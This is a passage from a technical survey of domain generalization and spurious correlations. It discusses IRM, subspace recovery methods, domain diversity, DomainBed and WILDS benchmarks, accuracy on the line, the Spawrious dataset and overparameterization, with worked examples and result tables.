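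### Why ERM uses colour when the digit is enough

In the examples so far, colour adds information that the digit lacks. But ERM often uses colour even when the digit determines the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

They begin with a case in which the digit is a single number equal to the label, and colour usually agrees with the label. Gradient descent on a linear classifier eventually approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that classify every training example by a margin of at least 1. Here, that solution gives colour no weight. Two things can still make a trained model use colour.

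The first is what they call geometric skew. Real digits vary, and the weights needed to separate them grow with the number of training images. It can therefore be cheaper to classify the majority by colour and use the digit's shape mainly for the few images with the wrong colour. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for those few images, divided by the size needed for all images. If colour is +1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin solution is between

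1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.04, the weight on colour is at least 0.6. Reversing an image's colour lowers its margin by twice this weight, so an image with a margin of 1 is then misclassified. If r is close to 1, the weight on colour is close to 0.

The second is statistical skew, which comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. In the simple case above, suppose that colour agrees with the label 95% of the time and training minimizes the exponential loss. The weight on colour quickly approaches about 1.5 and stays there, while the weight on the digit grows only with the logarithm of training time. The ratio of colour's weight to the digit's therefore falls extremely slowly, reaching a tenth after about 6 million units of time and a twentieth after about 14 trillion.

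Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect of statistical skew by making two copies of every training image, one with the usual spurious feature and one with the opposite. They duplicated the first kind until it was ten times as common. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, so any added reliance on the spurious feature must come from statistical skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in that feature, on both handwritten digits and small photographs.

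The explanation also applies to an attribute that carries no information about the label. In one experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When all test images were green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. The drop is attributed to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. The theorems cover only linear classifiers on simple tasks, so they suggest a mechanism for neural networks rather than prove one.

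### Finding the invariant directions directly

Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is a limit of IRM, not of the problem itself. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same Gaussian model with linear mixing, but look for the invariant features with standard linear algebra. Their first method, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

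1. Average the inputs with positive labels in each domain.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages do not vary between domains.
3. Keep only those directions, and train a linear classifier on them by ERM.

Only the spurious features have averages that change between domains. If there are d_e spurious features, ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 domains, the same as IRM. In the earlier example, the averages are (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), with the invariant feature listed first. They vary only in the difference between the two spurious features, so ISR-Mean keeps the sum of those features, as IRM does. Adding a third domain with averages (1, 1, 1) lets ISR-Mean remove both spurious features.

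The second method, ISR-Cov, compares covariance matrices instead. Among examples with positive labels, the difference between two domains' covariance matrices is

(σ_1² − σ_2²) × BBᵀ,

where B is the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the input, and σ_1² and σ_2² are their variances in the two domains. The invariant features cancel, so the directions in which this difference is zero are the invariant ones. Two domains are therefore enough for any number of spurious features, provided that the variances differ.

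Suppose the spurious features in the example have variance 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second. The covariance difference between the domains is 3 for each spurious feature and 0 for the invariant one, so ISR-Cov finds the invariant feature. IRM still fails with these two domains because a combination of the spurious features with weights −2 and 7 satisfies the IRM constraint.

Both methods make a stronger assumption than IRM does. They require the distribution of the invariant features within each class to be the same in every domain, as matching within classes does. ISR-Cov also keeps any spurious feature whose variance happens not to change across domains. Unlike IRM, neither method can get stuck in a poor local solution.

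Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious features, using 2 to 10 training domains. On the Gaussian tasks, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five domains. ISR-Cov matched it with two domains if the spurious variances differed between them. IRM needed more domains than ISR-Mean.

For real images and text, the methods were applied to features from trained networks, and each value of the spurious attribute was treated as a domain. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent on the datasets commonly used for group DRO.

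| Dataset | Network trained with | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

Both methods improve ERM networks a lot but add little to group DRO. Because both methods use the recorded attribute, group DRO is the fair comparison, and ERM followed by either method remains below it on all three datasets. However, they can work with fewer attribute labels. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% on Waterbirds with labels for only 10% of the training images.

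More classes can reduce the number of domains needed, because each class contributes its own means. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) prove that with k classes and d_e spurious features, ⌈d_e / k⌉ + 1 domains are enough if the means differ sufficiently. With 100 spurious features and ten classes, this gives 11 domains instead of 101. In the original Gaussian model, which has two classes, the second class adds no information because the class means are exact opposites. Regression again requires d_e + 1 domains.

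### Measuring how different the domains are

Domains that differ only slightly can satisfy all these conditions and still be useless in practice. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, relate the amount of data needed to a measure of diversity, γ. To compute it:

1. Take the average of each spurious feature in each domain, given the values of the invariant features.
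2. For each spurious feature, find the gap between its highest and lowest average across domains.
3. Square the largest gap, average this over the values of the invariant features, and take the square root.

If the averages do not depend on the invariant features, γ is the largest difference between two domains in the average of any one spurious feature.

The main result on diversity concerns a linear model in which every domain has the same invariant features, but the label shifts the spurious features by different amounts. Suppose that there are d features in total, k of them invariant, and E domains. The number of examples needed per domain is then proportional to

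k(d − k) / (E × γ²).

With less than half this critical number, every method's worst-case error in estimating the invariant directions fails to shrink towards zero. At least one method has an error that falls as the data grow when there is more than twice the critical number. Halving γ quadruples the data requirement, and if γ is zero in this model, no amount of data is enough.

A large γ is not sufficient, because it looks at one feature at a time. Suppose that two domains shift a pair of spurious features by (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then γ is 1, but the sum of the features shifts equally in both domains. The theorem therefore also requires variation in every direction, which it measures by the smallest eigenvalue of

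F = Σ over pairs of domains of (difference in shifts) × (difference in shifts)ᵀ.

For the two domains, the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Adding a third domain with shifts (1, 1) raises it to 1, but adding one with shifts (1.5, 1.4) raises it only to 0.01, although γ is 1 in both cases. The general form of the result replaces γ² with this eigenvalue, so the second choice would require about 100 times as much data. The eigenvalue can be positive only if there are at least d − k + 1 domains, one more than the number of spurious features. Linear IRM has the same threshold, but Zhou and colleagues note that fewer domains can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

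Their synthetic experiments, for example, used 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and only 4 domains, far fewer than the 17 that the general condition requires. Yet when they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features that a method correctly identified rose from 20% to 100%. Four domains could be enough because the invariant features were separate input variables, so the method did not have to consider every mixture of features.

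The experiments on real images are less informative about diversity. On Waterbirds, the "low diversity" setting has a strong spurious correlation common to all domains, and the "high diversity" setting removes it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% for IRM, but it also rose from 68% to 84% for ERM, which does not use differences between domains. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a worst-group accuracy of 61% and ERM 54% even with γ at zero, where IRM should have had nothing to learn from differences between domains, so something other than invariance presumably contributed to the gap.

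Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between domains. If the typical variation is small, they recommend collecting data from more diverse domains instead of more data from similar ones. The advice is sensible, but the check cannot detect a combination of features that happens to be equally reliable in every training domain.

### When enough data still means too much computation

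Invariant features can also be identifiable in principle but take too much computation to find. Zhou and colleagues prove this by assuming that a different problem is hard. In that problem, the label depends on a single combination of a few inputs, hidden among many others. Exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data, but they assume that no algorithm can do so in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

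To turn this into a problem with several domains, they generate data of this kind for each domain and add one spurious input,

W = m_e × Y + noise,

where m_e differs between domains. The hidden combination is then the only invariant predictor. Any efficient method that found it would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. Two domains are enough for the construction, and γ does not have to be small.

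The assumption resembles widely believed conjectures about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, but Zhou and colleagues say that it does not follow directly from known results. The earlier hardness result for invariant linear prediction, from 2025, assumes only P ≠ NP. The difficulty also has little to do with spurious features, because the hidden combination would be just as hard to find in a single domain without W. The theorem therefore shows that diverse domains do not make a hard learning problem easy, but it does not show that spurious attributes make the problem harder.

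Efficient methods can still work well when the problem has more structure, such as when spurious features have visibly different correlations with the label in different domains, or when invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each domain. On synthetic data designed to be difficult, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

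### Small samples

Many of these results assume unlimited data from each domain. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, a preprint from September, considers the opposite case and proposes ordinary regularization, which adds λ times the squared size of the model to the training loss. With E domains of N examples each, the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

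test loss ≤ training loss + β × √(log(1/δ) / (2EN)) + 2√2 × M × (average distance between training and test domains).

Here M is the largest possible loss, and β bounds how much the training loss of a fixed model can change when one domain's data are replaced. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. According to the paper, a larger λ makes β smaller, so strong regularization should help when data are scarce.

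The last term does not depend on λ or on the amount of data, and it can make the bound meaningless. In the original two-bit example, the average distance between the training domains and the test domain is 0.57, so the term is 1.6 × M. The bound on the test loss is then higher than the largest possible loss.

There also seems to be an error in the second term. Suppose there are 100 domains with one example each, and a model's loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one domain changes the average by at most 0.01, so β is 0.01. The paper's formula then implies that, with 95% probability, the expected loss exceeds the average training loss by at most about 0.0012. But the average of 100 such losses has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the expected loss often exceeds it by far more. The proof multiplies the deviation by the number of examples, although the training loss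 is already an average.

Even a correct bound of this type would not show how large the regularization weight λ should be. A large enough λ pushes the model towards a constant output, which is very stable but useless. Zheng acknowledges that the theory gives no rule for choosing λ.

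## Comparisons with ordinary training, 2020–2026

Each of the methods described so far does better than ordinary training (ERM) in some example that suits it. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether this advantage holds on common image datasets when every method gets the same network, data and amount of tuning. They compared ERM with eight other methods in the first release of DomainBed, their test suite, and none improved on ERM's average accuracy by more than one point.

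### DomainBed

The suite has seven datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, OfficeHome and DomainNet. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are turned by a different angle in each domain. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four older photo collections, and Terra Incognita has camera-trap images from four locations. Each domain serves once as the test domain while the others in its dataset provide the training data. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

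The version published in 2021 covers fourteen methods and 58,000 models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven datasets, with settings chosen using data from the training domains. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.

| Method | First release | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 66.1 |
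| MMD | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| V-REx | – | 65.6 |

IRM and group DRO have lower averages than ERM mainly because of DomainNet. In the first release, ERM scored 41.2% on that dataset, IRM 35.7% and group DRO 33.7%. Over the other six datasets, ERM averaged 71.3%, IRM 71.1% and group DRO 70.9%. DomainNet also explains why MMD's average fell in the published version. MMD scored 23.4% there with a standard error of 9.5 points, so at least one of the three repetitions must have gone badly wrong.

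The group DRO result also does not show how well the method works in its best-known use, because DomainBed has no recorded attributes and treats the training domains as groups instead. In the two-bit example, this version of group DRO still relies on colour.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz weakened one claim between the two versions of their paper. In the first, ordinary training (ERM) beat the best published result on all four datasets they compared. By 2021, a new method, Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), had reported 87.8% on PACS, against 85.5% for their ERM, so they claimed a lead only on average, with 81.9% against 81.6% for the best published results. RSC scored 85.2% on PACS when they ran it in DomainBed, so its reported lead may have come mostly from differences in the set-up.

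The published text still says that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings, but its own results show CORAL ahead by 1.8 points under one of them. None of the improvements was statistically significant, but with only three repetitions, the experiments could easily have missed a real gain of one point. The later methods Fish and Fishr beat ERM by only half a point in the same suite.

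Ties with ERM arise partly because many of the methods add a penalty to the ERM loss, and if the search finds a small weight for the penalty, the method is practically ERM. The size of the network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. That average includes the two MNIST datasets, which used a different, small network throughout, so the gain on the other five was about 5 points.

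Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that a statement that some method does not beat ERM holds only for a particular set-up. They also doubt that their datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the usual datasets have too few domains, with four in PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome and six in DomainNet. With four domains, three are left for training, and in the linear Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, three training domains let IRM exclude at most two spurious features.

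### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings, such as the weight of a penalty, and someone has to choose them before seeing the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of doing this:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back 20% of the data from each training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on it.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** Train without one of the training domains and measure accuracy there. Do this for each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the best average, and retrain on all of them.
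- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to evaluate a method, and they allowed only one look per combination of settings, at the end of training.

On Colored MNIST, this choice mattered far more than the choice of method. The table gives accuracy in percent from the first release.

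| Settings chosen by | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The 52% accuracy is an average over three test domains, with β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so being close to 50% does not mean that the model is guessing. In the two-bit example, ERM uses colour when the reversed domain is the test domain, and is right 10% of the time. When one of the other two is the test domain, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pool. ERM then uses the digit and is right 75% of the time. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53.3%, close to the measured 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same pattern, with the standard methods having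 poor accuracy in the reversed domain and high accuracy in the other two.

The same paper also added a fourth domain. Setting its β to 0.3 made little difference, but setting it to 0.8 brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one. The two-bit example shows why. Colour matches the label 80% of the time when the training domains are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which is more often than the digit does, but only 63% of the time when they are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, so relying on colour instead of the digit no longer lowers ERM's training error.

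When the test domain is the one where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, models that rely on colour score higher in training-domain validation than models that rely on the digit. The IRM run with the best validation score is therefore one in which the penalty had little effect.

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse, although it seems more sensible because it measures accuracy in a new domain. Suppose the test domain has β = 0.1, so the training domains have 0.2 and 0.9. A model trained on either one alone follows colour in the direction that works there, and is right only 10% or 20% of the time on the other. A model that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time, so the procedure selects settings under which training fails. The same happens when the test domain has β = 0.2. When the test domain is the reversed one (β = 0.9), colour predicts the label in the same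 direction in both remaining domains, so the procedure selects models that follow colour. The expected accuracies are therefore 50%, 50% and 10%, which average 36.7%, the same as ERM's score under this procedure in the published version.

With test-domain validation, IRM came within five points of the best possible 75%. Like the original experiment, this shows that training with the penalty can find something close to the digit rule, but not that a user could do so without labelled data from the reversed domain. The 51.8% is weak evidence against the penalty, because runs in which the penalty failed scored better on the validation data. But IRM did not benefit from test-domain validation outside the dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for it. Its average over the other six datasets was then about 69%, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

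Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. Krueger and colleagues suggest choosing them on a different dataset with several test domains. This could work for Colored MNIST if the other dataset also had an attribute whose correlation with the label reverses at test time, but to pick such a dataset, the user must already suspect what will change.

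*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that, even under DomainBed's rules, test data can influence the results through the range of settings that the search covers, and recommends evaluating each trained model on several test domains. A penalty can also produce invariance on the training domains but not on the test domain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that this is why most methods fail on Colored MNIST.

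### Hospitals, camera traps and two kinds of shift

WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, answers some of the complaints about realism and the number of domains. They chose its ten datasets with specialists from the fields concerned. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue images | 5 hospitals | 455,954 |
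| iWildCam | Identify animal species | 323 camera traps | 203,029 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict biological activity of molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 437,929 |
| Amazon | Predict sentiment of reviews | 2,586 users | 539,502 |

ERM performed substantially worse under the shift on every WILDS dataset, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not close the gap. However, Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which the shift did little harm, including street scenes from different places for self-driving cars and Yelp reviews by different users. The results therefore show that large drops occur in practice, but not how common they are.

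Performance can drop in a new hospital because the inputs are of a new kind (diversity shift) or because correlations have changed (correlation shift). Ye and colleagues suspected that DomainBed's near-ties came from averaging over these two different problems. To measure the two shifts, they train a network to tell training data from test data and then estimate how its learned features are distributed in each.

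They then compared ERM with 15 other methods on both kinds of dataset. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have mostly diversity shift. On these four, average accuracy was 71.1% for RSC, 70.5% for ERM, 70.3% for IRM, 70.0% for V-REx and 68.9% for group DRO. Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and the photograph collection NICO have mostly correlation shift. Most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets, so a method's rank depends on which kind of dataset dominates the average.

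This is a plausible explanation for the ties in DomainBed, where Colored MNIST is the only dataset built around a changed correlation. The ranking is less reliable, because a method gains or loses a point on each dataset depending on whether it beats ERM, and a small difference is enough. CORAL, for example, gets a point on PACS for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%, although the uncertainty of its own score is 0.6 percentage points.

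Ye and colleagues' comparison also varies the validation data along with the type of shift. They chose settings on the training domains for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, but on the test domain for Colored MNIST and CelebA. DomainBed had already shown that IRM beats ERM on Colored MNIST when settings are chosen on the test domain. Some of the apparent strength of invariance methods under correlation shift may therefore come from the better validation data.

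### Accuracy on the line

Most of these comparisons ask which method is best. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, instead asked how a model's accuracy on new data from its training distribution relates to its accuracy on a shifted test set. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On many datasets the models lay almost exactly on a line:

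Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the training distribution) + b.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the ends of the scale, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard photo datasets, and the shifted versions are new test sets collected in a similar way.

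| Training distribution | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Same regions, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

Longer training, more data or different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) again found the two accuracies correlated, on images with gradually increasing disturbances. Larger models were more accurate on these images, but in the model family it examined, size gave no benefit beyond what accuracy on ordinary images predicted.

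Where accuracy in a new domain rises linearly with accuracy in the training domains, the obvious way to do well in the new domain is to do well in the training domains, which is what ERM is designed to do. Harmful spurious attributes also seem unlikely in these cases, since a model that relied on one would do better in training and worse at test.

Tumour detection was a clear exception. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, or chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model, and strong data augmentation reduced but did not eliminate it. A hospital that compared these models on its own slides would learn very little about how they perform elsewhere.

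### Can the usual datasets reward the removal of a spurious attribute?

The line can also be read as a fact about the test sets. In the two-bit example, following colour instead of the digit raises training accuracy from 75% to 85%. If colour is wrong 22% of the time in the test domain, following it also raises test accuracy, from 75% to 78%, so a method that removes colour looks worse than ERM. If colour is wrong 40% of the time, following it lowers test accuracy to 60%. Ignoring colour improves test accuracy only when colour is wrong more than 25% of the time in the test domain.

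Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They examine the leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and find that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified because they cannot measure what researchers use them to measure. If this is right, ERM's strong results on these datasets are expected and provide little evidence about whether IRM or any similar method removes a harmful attribute.

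Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger of a spurious attribute with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on that dataset but does poorly on untreated patients. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend test sets without accuracy on the line, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation. They also warn against averaging over datasets. In DomainBed's test-domain results, for example, IRM's average was 0.3 points above ERM's only because of Colored MNIST.

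"Misspecified" is a fair description if the purpose is to test for reliance on spurious attributes. But someone may instead want to know which model will work best at the next hospital. If colour is usually wrong about 20% of the time in new domains, a model that uses it is the better choice there, and a dataset on which that model scores higher is a suitable test for this purpose.

A rising line also does not prove that the attribute is harmless, because models differ in general skill. In the test domain where colour is wrong 40% of the time, a poor model that guesses on half the inputs and follows the digit on the rest is right 62.5% of the time, the same as in training. A better model that follows colour on a fifth of the inputs and the digit on the rest scores 77% in training and 72% at test. Test accuracy rises with training accuracy across these two models, although the better one would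 reach 75% at test if it ignored colour. A comparison that mixes very weak and very strong models can easily hide this three-point loss.

### Looking inside the test sets

A test set can also hide the problem by mixing different kinds of examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each test set for examples on which models with higher training-domain accuracy do worse. Their procedure, OODSelect, gives each test example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize the correlation between training-domain accuracy and accuracy on a subset of a given size. They then measured the correlation on models not used in the selection to check that the result did not depend on particular models.

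The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the images. PACS contains very few such examples, so it is probably a poor dataset for studying spurious attributes.

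An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the result needs checks. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on examples that most models misclassify, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest images. The negative correlation weakened but remained when the selection used one family of networks and the test used another.

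Wrong labels could still produce the same pattern, because a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong for it. The paper's results for vision-language models make this less likely. These models, which had not been trained specifically for these tasks, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the same subsets. If most of the labels were wrong, the better vision-language models should also have scored worse.

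The harmful attribute remains unclear in most cases. In the chest X-rays, the subset differs from the full test set in sex, race, support devices and certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, but these differences do not identify the feature that misled the models. The other datasets provide less evidence, and automatic descriptions of the selected images were unreliable. Accordingly, the published abstract by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues is a little more cautious than the preprint. They write that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of mixing examples, where the preprint has "is often".

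Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. Colored MNIST fits this account. In the experiment by Ramé and colleagues, ERM failed in the reversed domain with the usual label noise but did well without it. Label noise limits how well the digit predicts the label, so learning colour becomes more useful in training.

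An invariance method may gain little over ERM when the labels are clean. Zhou and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on a version of Colored MNIST in which a model trained on grey images reaches 93%, so its labels must have much less noise than the original's 25%. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0% and ERM 69.0%. With 2,000, IRM scored 91.0% and ERM 90.0%. In many photo datasets, people chose the labels by looking at the pictures, so the labels are probably closer to the clean case, which may be another reason ERM is hard to beat on those datasets.

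### Spawrious, a dataset with reversed backgrounds

Models that rely on the background may still score well on most of the usual test sets. One remedy is to build a set on which they score poorly. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to generate 152,064 realistic images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They then ran a captioning model on each image and discarded those whose caption did not mention a dog.

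The dataset has two kinds of task, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own background. In the easy version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training domain are in a desert and 3% on a beach, while in the other the shares are 87% and 13%. The other breeds have the same shares, with a jungle, dirt or snow in place of the desert. In testing, every breed appears on a background that was assigned to a different breed in training, so a model that used only the background would always be wrong.

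In the many-to-many tasks, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds during training. In the easy version, one training domain shows bulldogs on dirt and dachshunds in the jungle, and the other swaps these backgrounds. Labradors and corgis swap snow and beach in the same way. At test, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on snow and beach, while labradors and corgis appear on dirt and in the jungle.

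The table gives test accuracy in percent for a pretrained ResNet-18, averaged over the three versions of each task. MMD-AAE is a matching method based on maximum mean discrepancy.

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.2 | 57.0 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 53.4 |
| Group DRO | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| CORAL | 76.7 | 64.8 |
| MMD-AAE | 76.5 | 67.3 |

These differences are much larger than those in DomainBed, which supports the view that the usual datasets cause the near-ties there. With a larger network, ResNet-50, no method reached 70% on the hardest version. Lynch and colleagues call ERM the worst method, but IRM has the lowest average with ResNet-18. The comparison may be slightly unfair to ERM, because they used its accuracy to decide which combinations of breeds and backgrounds to call hard.

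Matching feature distributions wins here, although in the two-bit example it keeps colour and discards the digit. The difference is probably due to how the backgrounds vary. Each colour is equally common in both training domains of Colored MNIST, but in the one-to-one tasks the share of pictures with the common background, such as the beach, rises from 3% in one domain to 13% in the other. Exact matching therefore rules out every feature that depends only on the background, but it allows features that identify the breed, because the breeds are equally common in both domains.

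IRM's definition, by contrast, predicts its low score on these tasks. Lynch and colleagues expected methods such as IRM to use the change from 97% to 87% to detect that the background is unreliable. But in both training domains, a desert background always appears with a bulldog, and a beach background is equally likely to appear with any of the four breeds. The distribution of the label given the background is therefore the same in both domains, so the background satisfies IRM's constraint perfectly.

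In the many-to-many tasks, neither criterion can fully exclude the background. In the easy version, every training picture with a dirt or jungle background shows a bulldog or a dachshund, and these pictures make up half of each training domain. A feature that records only whether the background is one of these two therefore satisfies both the matching criterion and IRM's constraint, although it is misleading for every test image. CORAL and MMD-AAE still beat ERM by 8 and 10 points on these tasks, so part of their advantage must come from something other than the invariance they were designed to enforce.

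## Balancing the data and retraining the last layer, 2020–2026

IRM and group DRO both stop working when a network fits every training example. Larger networks fit the training data more easily, so size could be a problem. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that every group counted equally.

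As the models grew, average test error fell but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training images exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, for a model that misclassified 17.7% of the training images in its worst group. Every model that fitted all the training images had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

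### Counting the examples to memorize

A network that fits all its training data has to memorize the examples that its general rule gets wrong, for instance by using noise peculiar to a single image. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorize. With 1,000 training examples in the two-bit example, following colour leaves 150 to memorize and following the digit leaves 250, so training would favour colour. Reweighting does not help, because it changes how much each example counts but not how many must be memorized.

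Subsampling does change the number. It randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, which here has 75.

| Training set | Examples | Wrong if following colour | Wrong if following the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, reweighted or not | 1,000 | 150 | 250 |
| Subsampled to equal groups | 300 | 150 | 75 |

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with one core feature, one spurious feature and many pure noise features. Without regularization, training approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights, and reweighting does not change that solution. The squared length of the weights needs to grow only with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature, which is noisy in every group. When fewer than one in 2,000 examples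 is a minority example and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the worst-group error is at least two thirds.

Those proportions are extreme, but simulations showed the same effect when 10% of the examples were in minority groups. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better. The explanation is similar to the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described in the same year.

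On the real datasets, subsampling left only 3.4% of the CelebA images and less than 5% of the Waterbirds images. Even so, a large network trained on the reduced CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%, respectively.

### When a perfect fit rules out invariance

Perhaps a better training method could fit all the data and still ignore the spurious attribute. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some cases no method can. In their model, an input with label y (+1 or −1) is

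x = y × (μ_c + θ × μ_s) + noise,

where μ_c is the invariant direction, μ_s is the spurious direction, and θ varies between −1 and 1 across domains. There are two training domains, one with θ = 1. For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any linear classifier that a method learns from the data and that fits all of them with some margin has, with 99% probability, an error of at least 50% in the worst domain. Another method, which does not always fit the data perfectly, can get this error as low as desired.

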